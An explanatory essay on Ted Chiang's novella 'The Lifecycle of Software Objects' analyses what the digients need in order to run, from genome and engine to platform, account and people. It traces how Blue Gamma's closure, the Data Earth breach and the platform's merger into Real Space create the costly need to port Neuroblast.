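# Platform shutdown and porting costs for digients in Ted Chiang's "The Lifecycle of Software Objects"

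## The novella and what a digient needs in order to run

Ted Chiang's *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) is a science fiction novella about artificial creatures that live in a commercial virtual world, and the people who go on caring for them after the companies behind them have closed or moved on. Subterranean Press, a small Michigan publisher, released it as an illustrated hardcover. The publisher's page, *Lifecycle of Software Objects*, describes it as over 30,000 words long and Chiang's longest work to that date. The publisher then put the whole text online for free in the Fall issue of its web magazine, according to the science fiction site io9's *Read Ted Chiang's groundbreaking novella about artificial intelligence online*. The free text was probably up by 9 October, since the blog Boing Boing (2010) had quoted a passage by then.

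The novella won the Locus Award for best novella in June 2011 (Locus, 2011). The Hugo Awards list it as the winner in the same category, presented in Reno, Nevada, on 20 August 2011. It lost the Nebula, the award of the American science fiction writers' association, to a novella by Rachel Swirsky, according to SFADB's *Nebula Awards 2011*. It was reprinted in the 2019 collection *Exhalation*, and Subterranean Press also lists it in the contents of its limited edition of that collection, published a year later.

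Ana Alvarado, a zookeeper who has retrained as a software tester, takes a job at Blue Gamma, a start-up that makes digients, digital organisms that live in a virtual world and learn from experience. Blue Gamma sells them as pets that can talk. Derek Brooks, an animator, designs their bodies. The pets sell well until they start to grow up and become hard work. Customers then suspend them (stop running them but keep the saved state), and Blue Gamma loses its revenue and shuts down. Ana adopts Jax, one of the company's mascots, and Derek adopts two others, Marco and Polo. They form a user group with the other remaining owners and spend years educating their digients. Then the virtual world, Data Earth, merges into a newer one called Real Space, on which these digients cannot run, and about twenty owners end up with a private, nearly deserted copy of the old world. Porting the digients, which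 means rewriting their software for the new platform, would cost far more than the group can raise. Ana is close to taking a job with Polytope, a company that breeds digients for work, in the hope of persuading its managers to pay for the port. The job would require her to wear a drug patch that induces affection for the digients in her care. Before she takes it, Derek signs a contract with Binary Desire, a maker of sex dolls, which will pay for the port in return for non-exclusive rights to Marco. He does so with Marco's and Polo's agreement, and largely to spare Ana the patch. Ana is heartbroken for Marco, but cannot deny that Jax now has a future. The novella ends with the port under way, still months from completion, and Ana telling Jax to do his homework.

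### The layers under a digient

In a Publishers Weekly review of *The Lifecycle of Software Objects*, the novelist Charles Stross warned that the story might be impenetrable to anyone unfamiliar with computers and virtual worlds, because so much of the background is only implied. Most of what keeps a digient running does appear only in scenes where some part of it breaks. Together, those scenes show that Jax depends on seven things: a genome, an engine, a saved state, a platform, a body, an account and people.

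A digient's genome is a set of digital genes that determines what sort of mind can grow, but not which particular mind does. Blue Gamma found its genomes by breeding. The staff raised batch after batch, Ana flagged any digient that seemed resentful of its peers or of her, and the developers kept that genome out of the next generation. Half of the pets on sale have a random genome from within the range chosen through breeding, and the other half are copies of mascots such as Jax. The owners seem to have real rights to the genomes, since the contract that pays for the port lets them keep making and selling copies of their digients. A genome is only data, so it can't wear out or fail as a company can, but it can be badly designed. Blue Gamma's digients all have trouble linking letters to sounds, a kind of dyslexia, and their owners have to accept it.

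A genomic engine is the software that turns a digient's genome into a mind and runs it. Blue Gamma's engine is Neuroblast; its rivals are Origami, Fabergé and, later, Sophonce. Blue Gamma owns the source code, and after the company closes, its former owners keep the code until Ana persuades them, years later, to release it. Jax notices nothing on the day Blue Gamma closes, because Neuroblast keeps running. The company also leaves behind a free version of the software that makes digient food, which had been its main source of income. But development of Neuroblast stops. Real Space appears after Blue Gamma has closed, so there is no version of Neuroblast for it, while the Origami and Fabergé digients move there without trouble. The lack of new versions therefore affects Jax only about six years after the closure, when his platform shuts down too.

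Jax's saved state makes him this particular digient. The system can record his mind at a given moment as a checkpoint, or snapshot, and later restart him from it. Blue Gamma uses checkpoints freely. Days before the product launch, a mascot called Lolly swears, having picked up the word from a trainer, and a co-founder orders the staff to roll all the mascots back three days. They lose their experiences from those days, including the first time they rolled down a hill. After the sale, owners hold the checkpoints, but never securely, since a spouse can almost always make a copy and at one point hackers can too. Chiang does not show a digient whose saved state has been lost, but the rest of the novella implies that with only the genome and the engine, Ana would get a newborn with Jax's inborn disposition and none of his experience.

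Data Earth, operated by Daesan Digital, is the platform: the virtual world and underlying software on which engines, games and avatars run. Daesan supplies the ground Jax walks on, the physics, and the portals he travels through, so the limits of its simulation also limit him. Surfaces in Data Earth have no feel beyond a coefficient of friction, and when the mascots first try out a robot body, they become fascinated by carpets and stair treads. The owners have no say in whether Data Earth continues. *Gary K. Wolfe reviews Ted Chiang* (Wolfe, 2010) describes the digients as "sentient beings whose entire universe is a market commodity", which accurately describes their dependence on the platform. When Daesan can no longer afford to compete, Data Earth goes off the market and the user group has to run a private copy.

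Jax can run without any platform. During the hackers' attack, Ana suspends him for safety and then spends an hour setting up Neuroblast on her own system. She has no Data Earth portal, so she loads his saved state by hand and wakes him in a robot body, where he finishes the sentence he had begun in the playground. Without a platform, though, he can exist only in the physical world, in a machine that somebody else has to own.

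In Data Earth, Jax wears an avatar that Derek designed, a neo-Victorian robot of polished copper. His physical body comes from SaruMech Toys, which plans to rent such bodies out for a few hours at a time at a site outside Osaka while the owners watch by camera. The head is a screen that displays the avatar's face. When Jax first looks up at Ana in Blue Gamma's lobby, he seems to have stepped into the room, and she has to remind herself that his code still runs on the network and that "this robot is just a fancy peripheral". SaruMech closes shortly after Blue Gamma does, and Ana buys the company's sample body at a discount. Years later, Jax breaks its wrist doing a cartwheel in her apartment, and she has to buy a new wrist and a new tile for the wall display. Jax steps onto the charging platform and returns to the virtual world unhurt.

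Everything Jax does in Data Earth, he does under Ana's account. In the attack she finds Jax in the list of processes running under her name and suspends him, and he freezes in mid-sentence and disappears. She can do the same to Marco and Polo because she and Derek have given each other full privileges. She has permission only to make the other digients in the playground nap, which leaves their processes running and open to copying. A digient has no standing of its own on the platform, and Marco and Polo exploit this by begging strangers for money, knowing that the complaints will go to Derek. They want to be like Voyl, a digient whose owner, a lawyer, has turned him into a corporation with its own Data Earth account, able to hold property and sign contracts, though the lawyer is still its director. Unless a digient is incorporated, it depends on an account that lasts only as long as its human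 holder. Derek wonders what would become of Marco and Polo after his death, and thinks it might be better to make sure that someone suspends them.

The last layer is made up of the people around a digient, namely its owner, other owners, the tutors they pay, and any friends it makes. Nobody owns this layer, and no contract covers it. It also fails most often. Far more digients in the novella stop running because someone got tired of them than because software broke.

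### Why a new digient is no substitute

The owners don't start again with new digients on an engine that Real Space supports, partly because they are fond of the ones they have and partly because teaching a digient takes a long time. The story differs here from the usual picture of artificial minds as things that a company can manufacture quickly.

A newly created digient knows practically nothing and lies on the floor twitching. Over a few months of its own time, it learns to interpret what it sees, move its limbs, and anticipate how solid objects behave. Blue Gamma has its digients do this in a hothouse, an environment that runs much faster than real time, so it takes only about a week. If "a few months" means three, the hothouse runs about thirteen times as fast as real time. At that speed, the eleven or twelve years that Jax has lived by the end of the book would take less than a year.

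But the next stage is language and social life, and for these a digient needs somebody to talk to. Human trainers live in real time, so the digient now has to run in real time too. Blue Gamma runs the digients' equivalent of sleep at high speed and employs trainers in Australia and England to take over when the West Coast office closes, so that lessons continue around the clock. This fits more teaching into each day, but each conversation still takes just as long.

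After hackers put copies of other people's digients into circulation, an AI institute in the story tries to develop digients without humans. It collects as many as it can that are able to read, mostly Origami with a few Neuroblast, and puts them on private islands stocked with text and educational software, which it runs at hothouse speed. For a while the digients keep up their school routines out of habit, but then they abandon them, treat every object as a toy, and lose the skills they had. The researchers redesign the islands, adding incentives and hardships, and a few populations avoid going feral, but none makes technological progress. The institute attributes this to a gap in the Origami genome, but Derek thinks the institute is at fault because minds need other minds to cultivate them.

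In the novella, the experiment does not quite settle the matter in Derek's favour. The test populations were mostly of one genome, and Ana later tells an investor, though she is far from confident of it, that a large enough society of educated digients could run at hothouse speed without going feral. The Sophonce engine is a harder case for him. Its designers favoured asocial, obsessive personalities, and a small fraction of the resulting digients will study alone for weeks of subjective time and outscore the others at mathematics. But these digients are narrow. One popular Sophonce digient wants only to solve puzzles. Another, an excellent personal assistant, will work only for the man who trained him, and it takes several years to raise an instance that will accept a new owner. So a digient can acquire a skill without much human company, but none in the book gains general good sense that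 way. Ana concludes that "experience is algorithmically incompressible", so twenty years' worth takes twenty years to acquire.

Anyone with a checkpoint of Jax can still copy him, along with his years of experience, at almost no cost. But nobody can recreate him from his genome. Marco and Polo have the same genome, yet Marco is outgoing and Polo is cautious, because Polo was created two years later and grew up treating Marco as an older brother. Late in the book, Ana meets a man who once owned another instance of the Jax mascot. He named it Fitz, ran it for a year, and never got much beyond baby talk with it. By the time they meet, Ana's Jax has built a synthesizer that he plays by dancing.

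### Reckoning the dates

Chiang gives no calendar years but marks time with phrases such as "a year later". The dates in this table come from adding up those intervals, with the product launch as year 0.

| Event | Reckoned date | Basis in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Ana learns of Blue Gamma's digients and takes the job | A year before launch | "A year later" leads to the launch |
| Product launch | Year 0 | Starting point |
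| Blue Gamma closes | About year 4 | Four successive markers of a year each |
| Hackers breach Data Earth | About year 6 | Two more one-year markers |
| Real Space becomes the leading new platform | About year 7, three years after Blue Gamma's closure | "Another year passes" |
| Data Earth closes | About year 10, six years after Blue Gamma's closure | One year, then "two more years" |
| Derek signs the port contract | Between years 10 and 11 | At least five months after the move to the private Data Earth |

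The sums could be out by a year or so, because each "year" is a round figure, but three details support them. When Blue Gamma closes, Ana has spent five years with the mascots, which fits one year before launch and four after. Soon after Data Earth closes, Neuroblast is described as a "dozen-year-old" engine. WorldCat's catalogue record for *The lifecycle of software objects* describes a story that follows its characters for more than a decade. The interval between years 7 and 10 matters most for the cost of porting. Blue Gamma was gone, Real Space was already drawing people away from Data Earth, and the user group was larger than the twenty or so who later had to split the bill, yet there is no mention of anyone starting on a port.

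## The maker closes, and the platform is breached

Blue Gamma closes about four years after the launch, and about two years later strangers break through Data Earth's access controls. Jax survives both events, although the closure leaves him without a maker and the breach makes his platform unsafe for a month. Together they are a fair test of which layers a digient can do without.

### Charging by the meal

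Chiang never gives the price of a digient, but says that selling digients wouldn't recover what Blue Gamma spent developing them, so the company charges customers each time they make digient food. He calls this a "razor and blades" model, which works only if customers keep buying the blades. In *The Razors-and-Blades Myth(s)*, the legal scholar Randal Picker describes the standard version, in which a company sells razor handles cheaply or gives them away, then sells the blades at high prices to justify the investment.

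Ana is partly responsible for the food's strong sales. Other companies offered only a few kinds of pellet. She knew from the zoo that a varied diet kept the animals happier and made feeding time more fun for visitors, so she suggested offering digients varied food too. Data Earth couldn't simulate real chemical compounds, so the developers added parameters to represent taste and texture, edited the digients' reward map (the settings that determine what a digient enjoys) to recognise them, and let customers invent their own recipes. The beta testers loved catering to their digients' tastes.

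In the first year a hundred thousand customers buy digients and, more importantly for Blue Gamma, keep them running, often all day. Some owners run their digients' sleep at high speed and share them with people in other time zones, so the digients are awake almost all the time and mature faster. This presumably helps food sales, since digients that are awake longer can eat more often, but it would also make them difficult sooner.

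In the third year, sales to new customers slow and, worse, income from food falls because more and more owners are suspending their digients. The developers had tried to breed for both intelligence and obedience and had failed. As the digients leave infancy, they want more from their owners than most people enjoy giving. Wolfe likens their needs to the responsibility of a parent, which is not what many owners had expected. Management had hoped that the mascots, the oldest Neuroblast digients running, would give some warning, but nobody could predict how digients would turn out in a thousand different households. The mascots also had professional trainers around the clock, which few customers could have matched.

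Blue Gamma's customers need food only while they want a digient's company, whereas a man with a razor keeps needing blades because his beard grows back. The customers can stop at any time without losing anything, because the digient's state is saved. Gordon (2012), in *Winsome Ghosts in the Machine*, compares digients to lab animals and adds that they are easy to ignore because their owners can switch them off. A dog owner who has had enough must at least find the dog another home. Blue Gamma also leaves most of the teaching to its customers, on the theory that experience is the best teacher, so its income depends on a very large number of people continuing to enjoy unpaid work that gets harder every year.

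### Rollback, a docile breed and the shelters

The company suggests, among other things, that struggling owners restore their digients from an early checkpoint, and managers talk of doing this to the mascots as an endorsement. This would suit the company, since a digient returned to a sweet-natured age stays awake and keeps eating. It suits owners less, as an early customer, Natalie Vance, had found with Coco, a copy of the mascot Lolly who turned naughty at a year and a half. Vance rolled her back twice, and Coco became naughty again both times, though it took a little longer the second time. Ana replied on the forum that such phases were probably unavoidable. An owner could keep working around them and spend months on a digient that never got any older, she wrote, or push through and end up with a more mature one.

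Blue Gamma's larger bet is a new breed with less cognitive plasticity, meaning that experience changes these digients less. The developers create it using better tools for analysing how Neuroblast's genes interact. They expect the new digients to settle down sooner and stay docile for good, but the only way to be certain is to let customers raise them for years, and the company doesn't have that long. It is also giving up its original aim of a pet that keeps growing more sophisticated. Too few customers are willing to take the chance. Staff discuss other ideas, including a breed that understands language but can't speak, but by then it is too late.

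Training the docile digients takes up Ana's working day, and Jax notices. She has told him that people pay her to play with the others, so he says he wants a job so that he can pay her to play with him more.

Meanwhile, volunteers open shelters for unwanted digients and try to find them new owners. Some volunteers keep the digients running continuously. Others restore them from their last checkpoint every few days, so that they don't develop fears of abandonment that would make them harder to place. Neither policy attracts many adopters. Occasionally someone wants a digient without having to raise it from infancy, but these adoptions never last, and the shelters end up just storing digients.

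Chiang doesn't say why the adoptions fail. A grown digient is probably as demanding for its second owner as it was for its first, and the second owner hasn't had the early months that made the first one fond of it. Anyone who wants an easy pet can buy a young one. Ana had worked in a zoo and knew that nobody can save every animal. She would have liked to keep the mascots from finding this out, but on visit after visit to the playground, one of them would notice that a regular playmate was missing.

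### What Blue Gamma leaves behind

By the fourth year the customers have shrunk to a small community of devoted owners, and the digient food they buy doesn't bring in enough to keep the company going. It shuts down but leaves behind free food software, so owners can keep their digients running for as long as they like. Chiang never shows what happens to a digient that gets no food, but the free software suggests that running one without food isn't practical.

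That leaves about a dozen mascots, which Blue Gamma could suspend. Ana suspended thousands of digients during the breeding work and doesn't think of them as dead or abandoned, so she concludes that suspending the mascots would hurt only the trainers. Any employee can afford to keep one in Data Earth, and she is surprised how few want to. Most trainers feel that it would be like continuing the job without pay. Robyn, the friend who got Ana hired, is pregnant and says she has moved on from digients. Ana and Derek take three between them. A digient called Lolly, presumably the mascot, is still around years later, so somebody must have taken her in, but Chiang doesn't say who did or what became of the rest.

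Jax and the other digients go on as before, and in some ways do better. Within a year an owner has written software that lets digients use some of Data Earth's editing tools from inside the world, so they can make solid shapes, colour them and combine them. They hold craft sessions every day. Another owner teaches his digient to recognise commands on flashcards, and soon a group that includes Jax is taking reading lessons. All of this can continue without Blue Gamma, but it depends on Data Earth, which Daesan keeps open for gamers and other users whether or not anybody still sells Neuroblast digients.

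Several critics overstate the company's importance to the digients' survival. Gordon writes that they "have no existence outside of the corporation" that conceived them, but they live in public Data Earth for about six years after that corporation has gone. Yaziji (2024), in *The Moth and the Bat*, writes that Blue Gamma goes bankrupt and that this sets off further waves of obsolescence. Chiang says only that the company shuts down, and Data Earth declines later for a different reason, as customers gradually move to a newer platform. Yaziji is right that the closure does lasting damage, but it takes years to affect Jax.

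*From Code to Character* (Baral, 2026) argues instead that digients can survive and develop only through constant human care. Care does explain why Jax is awake when so many other digients aren't, since Ana pays for his reading lessons with no prospect of getting the money back. *The Everyday Life of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), an article in *Science Fiction Studies*, argues that technology and the market dictate the digients' lifecycles, but that the characters can still make choices that ignore utility and economy. Ana's choice to keep Jax is one of these, though it is this cheap and easy because Daesan still supplies the world he lives in.

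### The breach

About two years after the closure, the Information Freedom Front, which campaigns against private ownership of data, publishes techniques for cracking many of Data Earth's access controls. At first this hurts gamers, as strangers are soon giving away their rare and expensive items. On the user group's forum, Helen Costas asks whether anyone might copy their digients. Stuart Gust replies that nobody would bother, because Blue Gamma would still be in business if there were any demand.

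This reasoning holds for thieves who want something to sell, but it doesn't allow for griefers, players who enjoy making others miserable. Minutes later, the virtual television in the playground where Ana is looking after Jax and his friends shows someone in a clown avatar hitting a digient's legs with a hammer. The victim is a copy of Nyyti, a classmate from Jax's reading lessons. A review in Strange Horizons credits Chiang with acknowledging that some people would buy digients only to torture them, though this griefer didn't have to buy one.

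Blue Gamma had anticipated abuse and given every Neuroblast digient pain circuit-breakers, which made it immune to torture and so unappealing to sadists. The griefer used the published techniques to copy Nyyti and then switch the circuit-breakers off. The safeguard built into the digient therefore depended on the platform's security, and the owners had to rely on Daesan for a repair.

Because of Data Earth's distributed architecture, anyone on the same continent as the playground might be copying Jax. Ana suspends the three digients she can and leads the rest through a portal to a small island in the Pangaea archipelago, where she hopes fewer griefers will be scanning. She makes them sleep and waits with them until their owners come. On the forums, some gamers argue that digient owners should wait their turn because digients have no monetary value, which Gust had earlier taken as a reason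 not to worry.

### Wait, move or run the engine at home

Daesan brings forward a security upgrade it had planned for the following year, but gives no date. An owner on the forum advises everyone to keep their digients suspended until it arrives. This is safe, since the techniques copy running processes and a suspended digient isn't running. It is also free, but the digient loses however long the repair takes. One of Jax's friends, Tibo, had once been distressed to discover this after a month's suspension.

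Lisma Gunawan, another owner, offers a second option, a private island that will run only code she has approved. The security hole in Data Earth presumably remains, but nobody can bring in the tools that exploit it. Visitors can't use anything they have bought recently, but Neuroblast digients will run without trouble. The digients would have one another for company but couldn't visit the rest of Data Earth. Ana asks for a place and gets an automated reply promising news when the island is ready. The user group later takes refuge there, and years afterwards it uses the same approach when it sets up a private copy of all of Data Earth.

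Ana doesn't wait for the island. She can't run Data Earth on her own computer, so she wakes Jax in the robot body using only a local copy of Neuroblast. This looks like his first visit to Blue Gamma's lobby, but now his whole mind is running on Ana's equipment. He sees which body he is wearing and asks whether she suspended him, which she had once told him she wouldn't do. She apologises and says she was trying to keep him safe.

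So a genome, an engine, a saved state and a body are enough for Jax to be recognisably himself. Blue Gamma and SaruMech are gone and Data Earth is off limits, yet he can still talk, remember and feel wronged. Ana can run Neuroblast as it stands without its source code, which she would need only to change it.

But Jax has nobody with him except Ana. His friends, his classes and the craft tools are all in Data Earth. Waking the other digients in the same way would give him company, but each would need a robot body, and Ana's friends' digients have been taking turns using hers. Marco and Polo don't get their own bodies until fabrication becomes cheaper, about two years later. Even with enough bodies, the owners would have to bring them together physically, which Data Earth had made unnecessary. Chiang skips the weeks that follow, so readers don't learn how long Jax stays in the apartment or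 how he takes it.

Daesan's upgrade arrives after a month and repairs the access controls, so the public continents are safe again, but nobody can trace the copies that people are running in private. Many Neuroblast owners can't bear the thought of what may be happening to those copies, so they suspend their own digients for good and leave the user group. Suspending the originals does not help the copies, and the originals were no longer in danger. The departures add to an earlier decline in numbers, which had already led Jax's playgroup to merge with another.

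## The closure of Data Earth

Daesan's security upgrade keeps griefers out of Data Earth, but customers still leave. About a year after the breach, most new virtual land is appearing in Real Space, which Viswa Media has built on a newer distributed-processing architecture. Two older rivals, Anywhere and Next Dimension, stop growing. Data Earth, which had been fairly stable, starts to shrink, and its continents disappear one after another because people have lost interest in them.

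That year Ana takes Jax to Siege of Heaven, the first new game continent to open in Data Earth in a year. Many players there bring a Drayta, a puzzle-solving digient that runs on the Sophonce engine. The original Drayta's owner trained him with a puzzle generator pirated from a game in Real Space, so even this Data Earth craze depends partly on a competing platform. One player has never heard of Neuroblast, the most popular engine on Data Earth in Blue Gamma's day, and asks Ana whether it's new. His teammate tells him it's "last generation".

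At first this does Jax little harm, and his social life improves. In the two years before the closure, he takes up tetrabrake, a scene in which people choreograph dances for four-armed avatars. Marco and Polo each join a fan club for a different serial game drama, and each keeps trying to win the other over. The teenagers who dominate these groups don't seem to care that some members are digients, and treat them like any other online friend they will probably never meet. But these friendships depend on both sides having access to the same virtual world.

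### A merger in name

After a flu pandemic, the economy goes into recession, and Daesan and Viswa Media jointly announce that Data Earth will become part of Real Space. An identical Real Space version will replace each of Data Earth's continents. The companies call this a merger of two worlds, which Chiang describes as a polite way of saying that Daesan can no longer afford to compete after years of upgrades and new versions. The recession determines when Data Earth closes, but the platform had already been losing ground for about three years.

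Real Space is Viswa Media's platform, and the novella doesn't mention a purchase of Data Earth, although Yaziji writes that a competing corporation called Real Space acquires it. He is more convincing when he points out that the story has no antagonist. Customers drift away for their own reasons, and nobody involved has anything against digients. Still, Daesan and Viswa choose to replace the old continents, and Blue Gamma's former owners keep Neuroblast's source code private during the years when Data Earth is shrinking, which prevents anyone else from starting on a Real Space version.

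Wolfe mentions two earlier stories about software minds whose platforms grow outdated, Walter Jon Williams's "Daddy's World" and David Marusek's "The Wedding Album". He writes that such stories mostly take the software's point of view and treat the passage of time outside as a reveal. Chiang's novella has no such reveal, because the reader follows the owners and has watched people leave for years.

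### Who gets across

For most customers, the merger just means they can visit more places without logging out and in again. In the past few years, almost every company with software on Data Earth has made a version for Real Space, but there is no Real Space version of Neuroblast.

| Who is moving | What lets them move | What they find |
|---|---|---|
| Gamers | A conversion utility, for games that already have Real Space versions | Their weapons and clothing, waiting on the new continents |
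| Origami and Fabergé digients | Real Space versions of their engines | A larger world than before |
| Neuroblast digients | Nothing, because Blue Gamma closed before Real Space existed | No way in |

A gamer's sword is easy to move because it is only an entry in a list. The game's company has already rebuilt the game and its swords for Real Space, so the utility only has to read the list and issue the equivalent items. Jax's checkpoint is also data, but no engine in Real Space can read it.

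Chiang doesn't explain the technical obstacle, though the breach showed that Neuroblast digients can think without Data Earth. They still need a world that supplies sights and sounds and carries out their movements. Neuroblast's developers wrote it to exchange these signals with Data Earth, and Real Space presumably handles them differently.

Which digients get ported to Real Space has little to do with quality. Fabergé digients can't read, and half the Origami digients stop improving on standardised tests, while the Neuroblast digients keep developing and do reasonably well if they get the allowances that dyslexic people get. Yaziji, however, writes that the market deems the remaining digients too crude and awkward, and that more efficient and popular products replace them. Porting doesn't depend on the maker's lasting success either. The companies behind Origami and Fabergé go into decline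 at about the time Real Space takes off, as the public loses interest in digients generally. But they are still in business when the platform appears, and Blue Gamma isn't.

They probably had some practice as well. Origami was the dominant engine on Next Dimension and Fabergé on Anywhere, but digients of both kinds also lived in Data Earth, so their makers must already have supported more than one platform. Nothing in the novella suggests that Neuroblast ever ran in any world but Data Earth.

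A program that nobody is paid to maintain lasts only as long as the platform it was written for. Neuroblast works as well on the day Data Earth closes as it did when Blue Gamma stopped developing it. But programmers write software to fit a particular platform, and if customers move to a different one, somebody has to rewrite whatever no longer fits. Companies do this work because they have customers or hope to get them.

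An upgrade to the same platform is easier for Neuroblast to survive than a port to another. Neuroblast survives Daesan's security upgrade without help from Blue Gamma, and Jax later says he had expected the port to be just another upgrade. Daesan had to consider its existing customers when it changed Data Earth. Viswa Media has never had Neuroblast customers, so it has no such reason to look after them.

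The rule has exceptions, since people also maintain software without pay. One owner, apparently unpaid, wrote the craft tools that Jax and his friends use. But rewriting a whole engine is a much larger job, and very few people respond when the user group asks for volunteers to port Neuroblast.

### A planet for twenty owners

The other way to keep old software running is to keep its platform running, and the user group does this first by setting up a private version of Data Earth with copies of many of the original continents. Chiang doesn't explain how the group gets permission, but private copies seem to have been possible for some time, since Lisma Gunawan had planned her own island during the breach, about four years earlier.

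That refuge was a single island. Processing power is now so cheap that the group can run dozens of continents, but within about two months it has only about twenty members, so there is more than one continent for each.

Hardly anyone lives in the private version of Data Earth. The human customers have moved to Real Space, and so have the Origami and Fabergé digients. Ana doesn't much blame their owners, since she would have done the same. Most of the Neuroblast digients have gone too, including many of Jax's friends. Some owners left the group when Data Earth closed, while others waited to see the private version, found it nearly deserted and suspended their digients. Each owner who gave up left it emptier for those who were still deciding. The dungeons, malls and stadiums remain in minute detail, but nothing happens in them. Apart from the owners, only the tutors visit regularly.

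*Atemporality and Abandoned Digital Space* (2012), a Cyborgology essay on how abandoned places affect our sense of time, starts from the description of this empty world. It argues that visitors to a derelict building can see from its decay how long ago people left, while an abandoned digital space stays exactly as it was when somebody last changed it, more like a time capsule. This fits the private Data Earth as a visitor sees it. Jeremy Brauer, who comes to look at the digients for a robot company, pulls at the branch of a shrub, watches it sway, and remembers how exciting Data Earth was when Daesan first released it.

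That description is less accurate for the digients who live there, because their owners keep adding things. When the publisher of a classic game makes one of its continents free, the group sets up a copy, and later Ana adds a racing game. She shows Jax around the classic game's continent and tries to explain why she loved it years ago. He can tell that the tour is one more attempt to keep him busy while he waits, and new places don't help him much if nobody else is in them.

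Another group of Neuroblast digients, the Xenotherians, had been isolated on purpose. Years earlier, some hobbyists had paid Blue Gamma to create them as an alien species and had raised them on a private continent called Data Mars, where everyone had to use a dialect of Lojban, an artificial language, around them. The hobbyists wanted them to develop a culture of their own. The end of Data Earth becomes a problem for this project only when Felix Radcliffe, one of its last members, decides that the Xenotherians are ready to meet humans. He would have sent an expedition to Data Earth's main continents, but the humans have left.

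The one advantage of the private Data Earth is that it keeps Jax and the others out of reach of Edgeplayer for now. Edgeplayer is a company in Real Space that sells access to a torture chamber for digients, and it takes its victims from the public domain so that nobody can accuse it of unauthorised copying. The user group has agreed that after the port it will verify who owns each digient before converting it, so that none enters Real Space without somebody committed to its care.

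### Jax at the keyboard

Jax's friends from tetrabrake visit him in the private Data Earth less and less often, because all the scene's events are now in Real Space. He can still exchange recordings of dances with them, but he can't attend the live gatherings where people improvise together, which are a large part of tetrabrake. Marco and Polo had drifted away from him over the years as they found their own interests, and now the three are together again because there is hardly anyone else. Ana and Derek talk every day, partly to think up things for the group to do.

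Jax can't make up for this in the physical world. The rules class his robot body as an unpiloted free-roaming vehicle, so he can't go into public spaces without Ana or her live-in boyfriend, Kyle. Otherwise he has to stay in the apartment, where he is bored and restless. He has already damaged a sculpture that Kyle loved, and after he breaks the robot's wrist, Ana orders him back to Data Earth. Before he goes, he says quietly that it isn't Data Earth. The group has reproduced the land faithfully, so he must mean that the people are missing.

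Kara.Reviews' *Review of The Lifecycle of Software Objects* calls this life a "prison sentence", imposed only because technology has moved on. It also says that only the owners visit, which leaves out the tutors and Jax's dancing friends. The comparison otherwise holds up fairly well, since the digients can't leave and don't know how long they will have to stay, although nobody is trying to keep them in. The comparison assumes that a digient can suffer from confinement. Chiang evidently meant this, since he told Singh, in *The Occasional Writer*, that he was most interested in software that is actually conscious.

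Ana finds an indirect way to get Jax into Real Space. He sits at her computer in his robot body and logs in as a person would. His mind still runs on Neuroblast. The robot looks at the screen, a camera tracks its gestures, and an avatar in Real Space moves accordingly. No port is necessary because Real Space treats Jax like any other user at a computer.

After weeks of this, Jax refuses to continue. He has little experience with an actual computer, and the camera doesn't track a robot's gestures very well, but Ana thinks they could have overcome those problems. The bigger problem is that he doesn't want to steer an avatar from outside, because in Data Earth he has always been the avatar. Chiang compares it to giving a jungle video game to a chimpanzee taken from the Congo.

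Jax's human friends also visit virtual worlds through a screen and seem happy enough, but they have lives away from it, while Jax can't leave his apartment by himself. Ana is in a good position to understand his complaint about the screen. When she first saw him in a robot body at Blue Gamma, she felt how much less it meant to work with digients through video.

The failed experiment also rules out the cheapest solution. If he had been content with a keyboard, the owners could have kept their digients in the private Data Earth and let them visit Real Space by computer, without rewriting anything. The other Neuroblast digients are similarly frustrated, so the owners conclude that the private world can only be temporary and that Neuroblast needs a port.

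### What the group can't run more of

The group has more computing power than it can use. In principle, it could populate the empty continents right away, because, as Derek reflects later, there are probably millions of saved Neuroblast digients in archives around the world. Nobody in the story suggests waking them, which is understandable, since each would need someone to raise it and the twenty owners can barely keep up with their own. The hothouse experiments had already shown that digients don't develop well when people leave them to themselves, even on well-equipped islands.

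Cheaper processors don't give people more hours to talk to digients, and the owners can't create friends the way they can create a game continent. Jax's friends go where their other friends go. The group pays people to come, but so far it has paid only tutors. The owners also spend more time with their digients as the months go by, though Chiang says this is no substitute for a fully populated world.

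Maintenance is scarce for a similar reason, since it takes the time of skilled people who would mostly rather do other things. The need for it will also recur. When Brauer visits, he remarks that Jax has been running for longer than most operating systems last, and that the first generation has taken so long to raise that its platform is obsolete. He is arguing against investing, but his remark is also a fair description of the owners' difficulty. Data Earth is already running when the novella begins, and it closes about eleven years later. If other platforms last about as long after a digient arrives, one that takes twenty years to raise will have to move at least once.

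After Data Earth closes, the user group has Neuroblast's source code but needs experienced developers to rewrite it for Real Space. The port would support Jax only as long as Real Space lasts. Near the end of the novella, Ana imagines him in a community of digients with enough money and skill to port itself whenever it needs to.

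## What the port would cost

A port of Neuroblast starts from its source code, which Ana has already persuaded Blue Gamma's former owners to release. Chiang doesn't say how she did it or whether they asked for money. They probably had little reason left to refuse, since the market for talking pets had collapsed.

### From source code to a running digient

The remaining work is to rewrite the code, test it and convert the digients. The rewritten engine must exchange sights, sounds and movements with Real Space instead of Data Earth, and run on Real Space's newer architecture, which divides work among many computers. The part of the engine that produced Jax from a genome and more than a decade of experience must still work as before.

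Programmers check a rewrite with a test suite, a collection of small programs that each run the code on a known input and compare the output with the right answer. For Neuroblast, one test might give the vision code an image of a red square and check that it registers one. Ana tests software for a living, so she could contribute a good deal.

The last job is to convert each digient's checkpoint into a form that the new engine can load. The group plans to check ownership at this stage, but how well the check works would depend on who controls the new engine. If the group published the rewritten code, as volunteers on an open-source project would expect, someone with a stolen digient could write a conversion program that skips the check. Chiang doesn't raise this problem.

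### The mouse

Ana tries to keep the group's difficulties from Jax, but one day she comes home from work to find him upset. He asks her whether porting is really more like uploading, which in the novella means scanning a brain and running it as software, and whether she has seen the video of the mouse.

In the video, researchers flash-freeze a white mouse and scan it with an electron beam that vaporises it one micrometre at a time. They then start up the copy in a simulated environment and thaw it. It has a seizure at once and dies after a couple of minutes of subjective time, the longest any uploaded mammal has survived.

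Ana assures Jax that nothing like that will happen to him. He answers that he would remember only a successful transition. He is right, because the owners could start him on a faulty engine, watch him convulse, shut him down, fix the fault and try again from the same checkpoint. The Jax who reached Real Space would have no memory of the failed run.

Ana then promises that nobody will run a digient on an untested engine. The group will first run test suites, which don't feel anything, and fix the bugs. Jax asks whether the researchers ran test suites before they uploaded mice. "The mice were the test suites," Ana admits. She explains that nobody has the source code to an organic brain, so nobody can write a test simpler than a real mouse.

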